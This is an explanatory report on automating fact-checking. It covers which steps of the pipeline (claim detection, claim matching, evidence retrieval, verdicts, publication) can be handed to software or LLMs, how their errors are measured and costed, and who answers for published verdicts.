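# Automating fact-checking: which steps can be handed to machines, and who answers for the verdict

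## The steps of a fact-check and the case for automating them

Fact-checking means testing a public statement against evidence and publishing the result. Magazines have long employed checkers to go over their own articles before printing them. Independent fact-checking organisations check other people's statements after they have begun to circulate, such as a minister's figure in parliament, a line from a television debate, or a post that thousands of people have shared. Full Fact, a charity in London, and PolitiFact in the United States do this work, and the news agency AFP and the British broadcaster Channel 4 run their own fact-checking desks. A published fact-check usually has a verdict, either a sentence or a label such as "false" or "half true", and an explanation with links to the sources, so that readers can go through the evidence and disagree.

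### One claim, from discovery to correction

As Britain's chancellor (finance minister), George Osborne said, "Real household disposable income is rising." Real disposable income is what households have left to spend after taxes and benefits, adjusted for inflation. Channel 4 checked the claim, and the computer scientists Vlachos and Riedel (2014) reprinted Channel 4's verdict in *Fact Checking* as an example of what a machine would have to imitate. The claim is ordinary, short and statistical, and official figures can settle it.

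Somebody first has to notice the claim. Full Fact's *How does Automated Fact Checking work?* (2021) describes how the charity's staff start the day by searching newspapers, political programmes, radio and social media for statements that may mislead people and do harm. They are looking for check-worthy claims, meaning factual statements that can be checked and are important enough to justify the effort. *Toward Automated Fact-Checking* (Hassan, Arslan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the distinction with sentences from American presidential debates. "But I think it's time to talk about the future" contains nothing to check. "Next Tuesday is Election day" is factual, but nobody needs a journalist to confirm it. "Over a million and a quarter Americans are HIV-positive" is worth checking, and so is Osborne's sentence. A machine at this step transcribes the broadcast, splits the transcript into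 sentences and scores each one, so that a person only has to read the highest-scoring sentences.

The next step is to find out whether anyone has already checked the claim. Politicians repeat themselves, and a recent fact-check of the same statement can save a day's work. Claim-matching software automates this search by comparing the new sentence with a library of published fact-checks and returning the closest ones. Paraphrases make matches harder to find, and an old verdict may no longer apply, since a claim that incomes are rising can be wrong in spring and right by autumn.

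If no earlier check will do, the fact-checker researches the claim. For Osborne's sentence that means finding the official income series, perhaps ringing a statistician, and asking the chancellor's office which figures he had in mind. Evidence-retrieval software turns the claim into search terms or a database query and finds the relevant tables and passages. It cannot so easily get an answer from the chancellor's office.

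Then somebody has to reach a verdict, which in this example depends on the period chosen. Income had grown in the second quarter of 2013, the latest with published figures, but had fallen by 0.1 per cent over the latest two quarters. It was lower over the latest four quarters than over the four before them, but higher in the calendar year 2012 than in 2011. Channel 4 reached a verdict that Vlachos and Riedel recorded as "half true". A machine at this step compares the claim with the evidence and picks a label. The arithmetic is easy, but choosing the period takes judgement. A system that retrieved only one of the four comparisons could have returned "true" or "false" even though its numbers were correct.

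Last, the fact-checker writes and publishes the article, and may ask the speaker to correct the record. Large language models (LLMs) are AI models that are trained on text and can read, write and search with tools. They can draft the explanation. Software can also help with follow-up. By 2021, Full Fact had a tool that compared tens of thousands of sentences a day with its recent fact-checks, so that staff could contact journalists and politicians who had repeated a claim.

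The steps of the fact-checking pipeline are finding a claim, matching it, gathering evidence, reaching a verdict and publishing an explanation. Organisations can automate any one step and leave the others to people. In full automation, a system reaches and publishes verdicts without a person approving each one.

### Counting a machine's mistakes

Researchers grade most of these steps with the same few measures. Suppose a debate runs to 1,000 sentences, of which 100 are check-worthy, and a program flags 80 sentences, 60 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged items that were correct, is 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent. Its recall, the share of items it flagged out of all those that should have been flagged, is 60 out of 100, or 60 per cent. Someone has to spend a little time reading the 20 false alarms, while the 40 missed claims are a problem because they go unnoticed.

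F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a program cannot get a good score by maximizing one at the expense of the other. A program that flagged all 1,000 sentences would have a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 10 per cent. The ordinary average of the two would be 0.55, but the F1 would be 0.18.

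ClaimBuster, which Hassan and colleagues built at the University of Texas at Arlington, sorts sentences into three classes: check-worthy claims, factual but unimportant claims, and sentences with no factual claim. On check-worthy sentences from past presidential debates, it reached 72 per cent precision and 67 per cent recall, an F1 of about 0.70. Its F1 was about 0.90 for sentences with no factual claim and 0.31 for factual but unimportant ones. The plain average of the three scores, called macro-F1, is 0.63, while the researchers' own average, which gives common classes more weight, is 0.82. A reader who sees a single score therefore needs to know which average it is.

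There is also a trade-off between precision and recall. In *Understanding the Promise and Limits of Automated Fact-Checking*, a 2018 factsheet from the Reuters Institute at Oxford, Graves described this trade-off in claim matching, where a looser search catches more rewordings of an old claim but also more statements that only resemble it.

### Many claims, few checkers, less money

The oldest argument for automation is about volume. Hassan and colleagues estimate that a typical fact-check takes about one day to research and write. Their data cover 21 American primary debates from 2015 and 2016, which contained 30,737 sentences. ClaimBuster scored 1,260 of the candidates' sentences above 0.5 for check-worthiness, on a scale from 0 to 1. CNN and PolitiFact together published 342 verdicts on those debates, some perhaps on the same claims. A machine's score is a rough guide to what deserved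 checking, but the gap is wide, and presidential debates are the events that fact-checkers cover most heavily. Claims can also spread quickly. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (Nakov, Corney and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which more than half the spread of some viral claims occurred within ten minutes of posting.

Fact-checking is a small profession, and it has begun to shrink. The Duke Reporters' Lab, a research centre at Duke University, has counted the world's fact-checking projects since 2014. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, found 437 active on 1 June 2026, in 116 countries, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects opened during 2025 and more than thirty stopped. In the United States the number fell from 65 to 61 over the year, and The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after almost two decades. The world still has more than twice as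 many projects as the roughly 180 it had at the end of 2016, but the growth that once seemed likely to narrow the gap has stopped.

Money is the main reason to automate fact-checking. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), the profession's umbrella body, surveyed 141 organisations about 2025. According to its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 76 per cent described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis, and about three quarters had budgets of $500,000 or less. Demand had not fallen. According to the IFCN's summary of the survey, *State of the Fact-Checkers* (2026), 62 per cent of the organisations gained audience during the year.

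Much of the lost income came from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which had paid fact-checkers since 2016 to examine posts on its platforms. According to PolitiFact, Meta sent them possible misinformation identified from users' feedback and from signals such as how fast a post was spreading. Fact-checkers could never remove anything, and Meta exempted politicians' own speech, so the scheme would not have covered a chancellor's remark about incomes. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States. Nearly 160 projects around the world, about a third of the total, were taking part at the time, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025). Participants who answered an IFCN survey had drawn an average of about 45 per cent of their 2024 revenue from Meta. One project in the programme, Logically Facts in Ireland, stopped publishing in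 2025 after losing its income from Meta and TikTok.

Meta's replacement for professional fact-checking is Community Notes, a system popularised by X (formerly Twitter) in which users write and rate corrections that appear under posts. In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards ending the professional programme there too, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, objected that the notes often rely on fact-checkers' work.

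Meta defends its switch from fact-checks to notes on the basis of volume, saying that notes in the United States now go on twice as many posts a day as fact-checks did. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (2026) reports that, of the posts AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025, 3.0 per cent of those on Instagram carried a note, compared with 20.5 per cent on X. Meta replied that its system is young. Both sides' numbers can be right, because the notes are going on different posts from the fact-checks. The episode is a warning against judging automation by output alone, because a cheaper method can produce more corrections and still miss the claims that professionals thought most worth correcting.

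The shortage explains why fact-checkers want machines, but it isn't evidence that the machines work, and it limits who can build them. By Graves's account, ClaimBuster had cost roughly $150,000 by 2018. Over a third of the organisations in the IFCN survey had a total 2025 budget smaller than that. AI has also become a competitor. At the profession's annual conference in June 2026, the IFCN's director, Angie Drobnic Holan, listed AI-generated summaries among the things undercutting fact-checkers' business models (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*).

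### From full automation to assistance

Early work aimed to automate the whole process. In 2014, Vlachos and Riedel defined fact-checking as assigning a truth value to a claim made in a particular context, and they split the work into four stages: extracting the statement, constructing the questions it raises, obtaining answers from relevant sources, and reaching a verdict. They then reviewed 221 fact-checks published by professionals to see which were suitable for automation, and kept 106, less than half. They excluded claims about causes, claims about the future, statements that were not about facts, and any verdict that relied on material unavailable online, such as a private conversation.

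The two researchers also argued that people would trust a machine's verdict only if it came with an analysis like the one a journalist provides. They still left the analysis out of the task, because they had no way to define the correct one and score it automatically. This difficulty remains, although their methods have been superseded.

Plans for automation were ambitious over the next few years. In 2015 the ClaimBuster team described the "Holy Grail" as a fully automated system that would be instant, accurate and accountable. Poynter (2015) explained that "accountable" meant the system would document its process well enough to withstand outside scrutiny. Full Fact's director, Will Moy, proposed a more gradual approach. Software would first recognise claims that had already been checked, then spot new checkable ones, then test claims of a fixed form against a single database. Checking any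 claim on any subject would come later. Yet a year later Full Fact described end-to-end automation as "well within our sights". FuJo's *Automated Fact-Checking Is Coming* (2016) quoted that phrase and reported the charity's plan to have a first fully automated system in use within a year.

In 2017, ClaimBuster's creators were still pursuing end-to-end fact-checking and expected their system to be the first to achieve it. It already gave true-or-false verdicts on some types of claim, but they had thoroughly tested only the part that finds claims.

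By 2018 the tone was more cautious. Graves interviewed fact-checkers and computer scientists, and both groups agreed that full automation was a distant goal and that, for the time being, the technology was more promising as a way to help people work faster. Full Fact and its Argentine counterpart Chequeado were building modules for claims about particular public statistics, such as the unemployment or inflation rate, which software could compare with the official figure. Systems struggled with claims outside such narrow areas. They could handle "Lesotho has a population of 2 million", which names a country, a property and a number, but had trouble with "Lesotho is the smallest country in Africa", because the program has to work out that it must compare Lesotho with every other country on the continent. Vlachos told Graves that he did not expect to match what PolitiFact or Full Fact do within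 "the next 5 or 10 years at least".

In 2021, Nakov and colleagues, one of whom worked at Full Fact, gave the most considered account of how to divide the work between people and machines. They drew on Full Fact's interviews with fact-checkers from 24 organisations, most of whom did not expect to use tools for automatic verdicts in the foreseeable future. The fact-checkers wanted help with finding claims, recognising old ones and retrieving evidence. The paper gave two technical reasons for keeping machines away from the verdict: accuracy was too low even on researchers' own test sets, and most public claims were more complicated than the ones in those sets. It also gave a reputational reason. Fact-checkers have influence only if readers trust them, and publishing a machine's wrong verdict could seriously damage an organisation.

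The two technical reasons concern the systems of 2021. Models are now far more capable, and can search the web, read what they find, do the sums on Osborne's four comparisons and write up the result. Fact-checkers already use them in their daily work, and automated accounts already draft notes on X. The old division therefore has to be tested again, one step at a time. The worry about reputation is harder to dismiss, because even a more accurate system will reach some wrong verdicts, and somebody has to answer for them.

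Which steps of a fact-check can people now hand to a machine, given how well it performs them and how likely a person is to catch its errors? If no person approves a verdict before it is published, who must justify it, correct it if it is wrong and bear the consequences?

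## How to judge whether a step can be handed over

A program that is right 95 per cent of the time may be good enough to pick claims out of a debate transcript and still not be good enough to publish verdicts on them. Accuracy matters, but so does what happens after a mistake. An editor can ask four questions of any step:

- What does an error cost, and whom does it hurt?
- Would anyone notice the error before it did harm?
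- Is checking the machine's output cheaper than doing the work by hand?
- Can the organisation undo the error?

Most of this test comes from general research on delegation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics of a task that bear on handing it to an AI system, including criticality (how serious a failure would be), verifiability (how hard and costly it is to validate the result) and reversibility. The question about noticing has a counterpart in the mathematical model in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), which includes the chance that a worker detects an AI system's error. Neither paper is about fact-checking, and combining the four questions into one test is new to this report.

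The answers differ a good deal from step to step. In claim detection, a false alarm wastes a few seconds, but a missed claim goes unnoticed, and the people it hurts may not be typical readers. Das, Liu and colleagues warn in *The State of Human-centered NLP Technology for Fact-checking* (2023) that choosing claims by how widely they spread can neglect minority groups, who may be more vulnerable to misinformation.

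The time needed for checking can vary even within a step. Confirming that a quotation appears in a linked document takes seconds, but checking whether the search missed a better document can take as long as searching again. As for undoing errors, Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one. Publishing a verdict is like sending the email: an organisation can correct the article, but many people who read the first version will never see the correction.

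### What a 5 per cent error rate costs

A simple formula combines the main quantities:

expected cost per item = error rate × chance the error goes unnoticed × harm

"Unnoticed" here means that nobody catches the error before it does harm. Suppose 5 per cent of the sentences a program flags are false alarms. A fact-checker reads every flagged sentence but misses one false alarm in ten, and each missed false alarm wastes $20 of research time. The expected cost is 0.05 × 0.1 × $20, or 10 cents per flagged sentence.

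Now suppose that a system publishes verdicts without human review and that 5 per cent of them are wrong. The chance of an error going unnoticed before publication is then 1. If each wrong verdict does $5,000 of harm, including the complaint, the correction, the misled readers and the injury to anyone wrongly accused of lying, the expected cost per verdict is 0.05 × 1 × $5,000, or $250. That is 2,500 times the cost of the false alarms, at the same error rate. The dollar figures are invented, but even if $5,000 is ten times too high, the ratio is still 250.

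The cost of checking has to be added to the formula. An editor who catches 80 per cent of the wrong verdicts reduces the expected harm from $250 to $50. If the editor's time costs $100 per verdict, the net benefit of review is $100. An editor who catches only 30 per cent prevents $75 of harm at a cost of $100. With these figures, review is worth its cost only if the editor catches more than 40 per cent of the wrong verdicts.

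An average can also hide the most harmful errors. A wrong verdict on the safety of a drug could do more damage than hundreds of wrong verdicts on politicians' boasts, so an editor might let machines check the boasts but keep people checking claims about drug safety.

Huang and colleagues compare doing a task by hand, delegating it and checking the result, and delegating it without checking. In their example, the worker gets 75 per cent of tasks right and the AI system gets 65 per cent right, so delegating without checking lowers the success rate to 65 per cent. With checking, the worker redoes any task in which they spot an AI error. Catching about 38 per cent of the AI's errors brings the rate back to 75 per cent, and catching all of them raises it to 91 per cent. A machine that is less accurate than the person can therefore improve the result if the person catches enough of its errors.

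For any given amount of checking, the worker's payoff in this model rises or falls in a straight line with the share of tasks delegated. The best choice is therefore to delegate everything or nothing, and a very small difference in a worker's ability to spot errors can change which is better. The worker's best choice may also be bad for the employer. In a newsroom, the person on deadline spends the time on checking, while the organisation bears most of the damage from a wrong verdict. These results assume rational workers in a simplified setting, and the basic model leaves out the loss from rejecting a correct output. But they suggest that two competent fact-checkers could sensibly use the same tool in opposite ways.

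### Suggesting, acting unless stopped, acting alone

A step can also be handed over in part. Researchers who study how people work with machines have long used scales to describe the degree of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Designers can automate each to a different level, from no help to a computer that acts on its own and ignores the person. A fact-checking desk might fully automate the transcription of broadcasts, partly automate the comparison of claims with evidence, and leave verdicts and publication to its staff.

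Their scale has ten levels, but three degrees are enough for most decisions about fact-checking. The machine may suggest a draft verdict, which waits until an editor approves it. It may act unless stopped, publishing the verdict after, say, ten minutes if no editor objects. Or it may act alone. When the editor is busy, a system that only suggests publishes nothing, while one that acts unless stopped publishes everything. A system that publishes unless stopped therefore counts as full automation, even if an editor is nominally watching, because no person approves each verdict.

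An editor with a veto over 200 verdicts in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes to check each one. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the management term "span of control", the number of workers one manager can supervise, and argue that designers need to establish how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. Requiring the editor to approve every verdict doesn't remove the problem, because an editor who relies too much on the machine can end up approving verdicts without checking them.

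People may also be slow to take over when automation fails. In the experiment reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people performed a simulated control task at various levels of automation, with occasional failures. Automating the execution of the task helped them most, but only while the system worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the task themselves recovered less well. Performance was also significantly worse when people and the system generated options jointly than when either did so alone, so a mixed team is not necessarily best. A simulator study of thirty people is limited evidence about editors, who usually have more time to react.

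A desk that has let software do its research for a year may struggle to recover if the software fails. *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, forbids this kind of dependence. Systems must not rely so heavily on automation, or on skills that automation has eroded, that people can no longer recover from emergencies or do the work manually.

### Autonomation

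Watching a machine that is nearly always right is dull work. Toyota's solution was to build machines that stop themselves, which it calls "autonomation" (*jidoka* in Japanese) rather than "automation". The idea goes back to the group's founder, Sakichi Toyoda, who invented a loom that stopped when a vertical thread broke or ran out. On a modern line, according to Toyota, a machine that detects an abnormality stops and lights up a board, so people need to respond only then. Workers can also stop the line themselves by pulling a cord. Toyota insists that people first learn to do the work well by hand, because otherwise they can't define what the machine should treat as abnormal.

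*Autonomation, not Automation* (Hrckova, Moro and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to fact-checking. It distinguishes an autonomated system from an "automatic" one, which runs without human intervention, and from an "automated" one, which is controlled by technology but needs human input or monitoring. Autonomation separates the machine's work from the person's. People don't have to judge continuously whether the machine is right, but they can inspect its work and quickly correct its mistakes. The paper recommends AI support mainly for filtering the content that fact-checkers monitor, searching existing fact-checks and retrieving evidence. Hrckova and colleagues saw no urgency in automating verdicts, which require human judgement and were not a problem for the fact-checkers they interviewed.

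Full automation and autonomation both free people from watching the machine, but only autonomation requires the machine to stop when something goes wrong. It therefore depends on how well the machine detects faults. A broken thread is easy to detect, and so are some fact-checking errors. Software can stop when a search returns nothing, when two official sources disagree, or when a number in the draft is missing from the table cited for it.

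Other errors trigger no alarm. A system that tested George Osborne's claim against only one of the four income comparisons would still have produced a correct number from an official source. A model's own confidence is not a dependable alarm either, because current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong, as Tomašev and colleagues note. Autonomation therefore suits steps whose failures software can recognise, and it is not yet clear that choosing a fair comparison is one of them.

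### How errors add up

Suppose a claim goes through four automated steps, each of which is right 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four steps are right is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, so nearly one claim in five has an error in at least one step. Not all of these errors lead to a wrong verdict, since a false alarm at the start may only lead to an unnecessary check.

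But errors are often not independent. Nakov and colleagues give the example "The COVID death rate is rising", which could refer to deaths in the whole population or among the infected, in any country and over any period. A system that picks the wrong reading at the start will probably retrieve the wrong figures and then reach the wrong verdict, making several errors on one claim. If all the errors fell on the same 5 per cent of claims, 95 per cent of claims would be free of errors, compared with 80 per cent if no claim had more than one error. The 81 per cent figure is therefore close to the worst case, as long as each step is right 95 per cent of the time in use.

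That condition is doubtful. Das and colleagues found that researchers tended to evaluate the parts of the pipeline separately rather than as a whole. A program that reaches good verdicts from carefully chosen evidence may do worse with whatever a search engine returns. The steps also don't always follow a fixed order. It may take a search for evidence to show whether a claim can be checked, and the evidence may itself need checking. Later steps may therefore catch earlier mistakes, but only if the system can go back. The FAA standard requires designers to test new components together with the complete system and to test what happens when the automation fails, and both rules would suit fact-checking software.

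Dependence between errors also weakens the popular remedy of having a second model check the first. If the two models err independently, each on 5 per cent of claims, both will be wrong on only one claim in 400. If they misread the same claims in the same way, the second will miss the first one's mistakes, and the error rate will stay close to 5 per cent.

### Compared with no fact-check at all

Even a system with a known error rate may be worth using if the alternative is worse, and there are so few fact-checkers that without a machine's verdict, a claim will usually get none. Das and colleagues cite reports from practitioners that a fact-check has little effect on a false story unless it appears within the first few hours, so a fairly good verdict published immediately may help readers more than an excellent one published the next day.

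A system that is right 95 per cent of the time publishes 19 right verdicts for every wrong one. Publishing all its verdicts is better than publishing none if a wrong verdict does less than 19 times as much harm as a right one does good. At 99 per cent accuracy, the limit is 99 times. Verdicts on routine claims about published statistics meet this condition fairly easily, but verdicts on accusations of fraud may not.

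This sum treats harms and benefits as interchangeable, but they often fall on different people. Someone a machine wrongly calls a liar gets little comfort from the 19 other verdicts it got right. The sum also treats the value of a correct verdict as fixed, but readers who have seen an organisation publish several wrong ones may stop believing the rest, including those its staff researched by hand. And if the organisation pays for the system by dismissing fact-checkers, the alternative to the machine's verdict was a human fact-check for any claim they would have covered.

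A middle course is to use automatic verification as an internal tool, which Nakov and colleagues suggest may be more valuable. The tool lays out the evidence, the reasoning and a conclusion before a fact-checker writes the article. If this lets a newsroom publish within an hour, an unreviewed verdict should be compared with a fact-checker's article that appears an hour later.

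## Finding claims worth checking

A newsroom can publish a fact-check within an hour only if somebody notices the claim in the first few minutes. Nyariki (2025) reports in *The UK’s fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections* that Full Fact's software processes more than 300,000 sentences a day. The charity has 15 full-time journalists, according to News Machines' *How Full Fact scales human fact checking with AI*. At ten seconds a sentence, each journalist would need more than 55 hours to read an equal share of one day's sentences.

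### From a broadcast to a shortlist

Software first collects articles, posts and transcripts of broadcasts, and splits them into sentences. If a transcript has "fifteen" where a minister said "fifty", every later step works on the wrong claim. A sentence such as "It has halved since we took office" can't be understood unless the program also keeps the sentence before it.

The next step is to separate factual claims from everything else. *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2024) contrasts a football fan's opinion that one team is the best in the tournament with the statement that the United States will co-host the next World Cup, which evidence can settle. Nobody knows whether the evidence exists until they have looked for it, so programs at this stage judge only whether a sentence asserts something about the world. They keep George Osborne's "Real household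 disposable income is rising" but reject "Incomes will rise next year" because it is a prediction.

Full Fact's head of AI, Andy Dudfield, described the charity's filter in Computing's *Scaling up fact checking*. It removes opinions and predictions, then concentrates on claims that include numbers or describe how politicians voted, because trusted sources can settle both. It then picks out names, places and topics, and traces quotations to their origin. A newspaper may have reported one politician's account of what another said, and the fact-check has to attribute the claim to the right one.

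Last, the program scores the remaining sentences for check-worthiness, ranks them and passes the list to an editor. Full Fact's dashboard links each claim to the original clip or post and lets users search by topic or speaker. When a popular two-hour podcast spread vaccine misinformation, the tool found the relevant passage, which Full Fact says saved its staff a lot of time.

Journalists can ignore a list of claims even when the list is good. From about 2017 the Duke Reporters' Lab ran a service that emailed journalists the statements from cable news and Twitter that ClaimBuster had scored highest. The lab's directors wrote in *A lesson in automated journalism* (Nieman Lab, 2020) that journalists used the emails less than the lab had hoped. The emails looked the same every day and included remarks by cable news reporters, whom fact-checkers had little interest in checking. In September 2019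 the lab had a student pick the best claims and write a separate message. The first message led PolitiFact to check a tweet from Joe Biden's campaign about immigration raids on workplaces. The student still relied on ClaimBuster's list, because the lab could not have searched that much material by hand.

### How programs score a sentence

ClaimBuster learned from sentences that people had sorted into its three classes. Nakov and colleagues describe how it used clues such as each sentence's words, parts of speech, names, emotional tone and length. Such a program can learn that numerals are common in check-worthy sentences without understanding what the numbers mean.

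In 2019 Full Fact's engineers used BERT, a Google language model already trained on large amounts of English text. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on tens of thousands of human annotations so that it could label claims by type, such as a numerical claim, a prediction or a personal belief. During a general election, fact-checkers used these labels to sort the parties' statements and find the checkable ones quickly.

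LLMs can do the same job from written instructions. Amatya, V and Setty (2026) print their full prompt in *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*. They tell the model to act as an impartial fact-checker and describe six tiers of check-worthiness, from high-stakes claims about society backed by numbers or studies, through hearsay and personal stories, to opinions and slogans. They give it one example from each tier, and it then scores the new sentence between 0 and 1 and justifies the score in up to 100 words. An editor can change the priorities by rewriting the prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier needs new labelled sentences.

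The standard comparison of systems that pick out claims worth checking is CheckThat!, an annual competition in which research teams work on the same data. Its last check-worthiness contest was in 2024, so the official scores are two years old. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Check-Worthiness Estimation* (Hasanain, Suwaileh and colleagues, 2024) reports best F1 scores of 0.80 for English, 0.73 for Dutch and 0.57 for Arabic. The English winner was a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B, a small open model. The organisers then moved on to other steps. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) lists this year's three tasks as finding the scientific paper behind a post, checking numerical claims and writing whole fact-checking articles. It also notes that experts have repeatedly called check-worthiness particularly important to them.

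Newer studies have produced conflicting results on whether fine-tuned models or LLMs are better. Hyben, Kula and colleagues (2026), in *MultiCW*, tested both on sentences in 16 languages. The best fine-tuned model classified 92 per cent correctly, against 79 per cent for the best LLM, but the LLMs were from the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 generation and received no examples. Amatya and colleagues tested the more recent GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and both beat a fine-tuned model that a start-up was already using in production. On sentences from the 2016 presidential debates, the F1 for check-worthy claims was 0.69 for GPT-5.2, 0.63 for Claude and 0.51 for the fine-tuned model.

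Those scores are surprisingly low. ClaimBuster's makers reported about 0.70 in 2017, on a different selection of debate sentences, and nobody would say that language models have learned nothing about English since then. A more likely explanation is that the models understand the sentences well enough but don't share the annotators' idea of what is worth checking. A correction that Amatya and colleagues tested supports this reading. They find the labelled sentences most similar to the new one, measure how far the model's scores for them differed from the human labels, and adjust the new score by the average difference:

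adjusted score = model's score + average of (human label − model's score)

Suppose a model gives a sentence a score of 0.8. It gave the ten most similar sentences an average of 0.7, but people had marked only three of the ten as check-worthy, an average label of 0.3. The correction is −0.4, so the sentence's score falls to 0.4, below the cut-off of 0.5. With ten neighbours, this correction raised Claude's F1 on the debates from 0.63 to about 0.72 without changing the model. The gain for GPT-5.2 was much smaller.

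### Ten thousand sentences

Suppose a day's transcripts contain 10,000 sentences, of which 200 are check-worthy, and a program has a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.30. It finds 180 of the 200 claims and misses 20. Those 180 are only 30 per cent of the sentences it flags, so it flags 600 in total, and 420 of them are false alarms.

Even with a precision of 0.30, the program saves most of the reading time. At ten seconds a sentence, the flagged list takes 100 minutes to read, including 70 minutes for the 420 false alarms, while all 10,000 sentences would take almost 28 hours. The 20 missed claims lie among 9,400 rejected sentences, about one in every 470, and no one has a reason to look there. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of these misses, since the program classifies 95.6 per cent of the sentences correctly, while one that flagged nothing would get 98 per cent.

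The example is also harder than it looks because check-worthy claims are much rarer in it than in the usual tests. In the 2024 English contest, they made up 26 per cent of the test sentences. *FactFinders at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), the winning team's paper, reports an average precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.84 for its model, so the model wrongly flagged about 7 per cent of the sentences not worth checking. At the same error rates, it would find 168 claims in the 10,000 sentences but raise about 700 false alarms, reducing its precision to 19 per cent. Gemma 3 4B, a small model that Amatya and colleagues tested, had a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.36 on the 2016 debates. On the 10,000 sentences, its precision would be about 3 per cent, and it would flag more than half the transcript. An editor choosing a tool should therefore test it on an ordinary day's material before trusting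 a published score.

The order of the list matters because a program can flag more sentences than an editor has time to read. If 2 per cent of Full Fact's 300,000 daily sentences were check-worthy, a program as good as the one in the example would flag 18,000 sentences, which would take 50 hours to read. An editor would start at the top and stop when time ran out. If the editor stopped at the 300th sentence, a good claim in 700th place would be missed, but it would still count towards the program's recall.

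### Looking for the misses

The only way to learn about misses is to read some of the rejected sentences. Suppose a fact-checker draws 1,000 of the 9,400 at random, reads them without seeing their scores, and finds two that were worth checking. That suggests about 19 misses among all 9,400 and a recall of about 90 per cent. With only two misses in the sample, though, the estimate is imprecise. By the usual 95 per cent margin of error, the true number of misses could be anywhere from 2 to nearly 70, and recall anywhere from 73 to 99 per cent. Pooling the samples from several weeks would narrow the range.

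A desk can also read more of the sentences just below the cut-off, where misses are probably more common. It might read half of the sentences that scored between 0.3 and 0.5 and a twentieth of those below 0.3, then count each miss from the first group as two and each from the second as twenty. Low-scoring sentences still need some attention because Gemma gave 0.3 to "I have no loans from Russia", which the annotators considered check-worthy, and only 0.1 to "President Obama said you keep your doctor, you keep your plan." Correcting scores can also create new misses. Gemma had rightly flagged a sentence about African-American communities being "decimated", but the adjustment from similar sentences lowered its score to 0.07.

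Checking a sample of rejected claims cannot reveal claims that never entered the system, such as those made on an unmonitored radio station or in a private chat group. A fact-checking desk needs tips from readers to find these.

### Why old fact-checks are poor teachers

Researchers have built training data from debates by labelling the claims a newsroom checked as worth checking and all the others as not. Nakov and colleagues warn that this record is unreliable, because fact-checkers lack the time to check many claims that deserve it. The problem mostly affects the negative labels, since an editor chose the claims labelled positive, which makes those labels fairly dependable. One remedy is to treat unchecked claims as unknown instead of unworthy. Another is to have people label every sentence, as ClaimBuster's makers did, though the annotators then bring their own idea of what matters.

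The archive can also pass on a political slant. Suppose the government and the opposition each made 100 check-worthy claims last year, and a desk checked 40 of the government's and 20 of the opposition's. The editors may have had a good reason, since governments make decisions and have figures to defend. But a program trained on this archive could learn to treat one party's vocabulary as a sign of check-worthiness. It would then list more of that party's claims, editors would pick from that list, and next year's archive would be even more lopsided.

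The choice of negative examples causes a different problem. For formal writing, *MultiCW* takes its check-worthy examples from fact-checking articles and its negative examples from Wikipedia. A model could score well by recognising an encyclopedia's style, without learning to judge importance. This may partly explain why the best model got 97 per cent right on formal text and 88 per cent on informal text.

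Bias by topic can come from the rules themselves. A filter that favours numbers will favour economic claims over an invented story about a crime. It will also flag more claims in countries with good official statistics, and some governments choose not to publish any. Accuracy also varies by language. Hyben and colleagues found that fine-tuned models classified 96 to 98 per cent of Portuguese, French and German sentences correctly but only 80 or 81 per cent of Arabic ones. The low Arabic score in CheckThat! is weaker evidence of a language gap, because the Arabic test used tweets about the war in Gaza and the English one used debate transcripts.

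A desk can look for these biases by using its sample of rejected sentences to estimate recall separately for each party, topic and language. Overall recall of 90 per cent could be an average of 95 per cent for one party and 85 per cent for the other.

### Ranking by harm

Check-worthiness scores mostly measure whether a sentence resembles the claims fact-checkers like. Full Fact now adds an estimate of the harm a claim could do. According to Nyariki, the system weighs how wrong the claim is, how believable it sounds and how likely it is to make people act. The approach comes from Peter Cunliffe-Jones, founder of Africa Check, who studied cases where falsehoods led to violence, including mob attacks on health workers during the 2014 Ebola outbreak and lynchings in India after WhatsApp hoaxes about child kidnappers.

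The Indian hoaxes show how much the ranking rule matters. A message that strangers have been seen stealing children from a village contains no statistic and concerns an isolated incident. Under Amatya and colleagues' prompt, it would belong in the low tier, which covers "isolated incidents, hearsay". Under a harm score, it should rank near the top because it is easy to believe and calls for immediate action.

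Harm scores are difficult to assign because somebody or something has to estimate how wrong a claim is before anyone has checked it. Full Fact says in *How AI can help fact checkers* that it never asks a generative model whether a claim is true, because no model can reliably answer that. An estimate used only to order a list doesn't need to be as reliable as a verdict, but it can still do damage. A falsehood that a model rates as plausible may sink down the list, and readers most need help with plausible falsehoods. A desk that uses harm scores should therefore include low-scoring claims in its sample.

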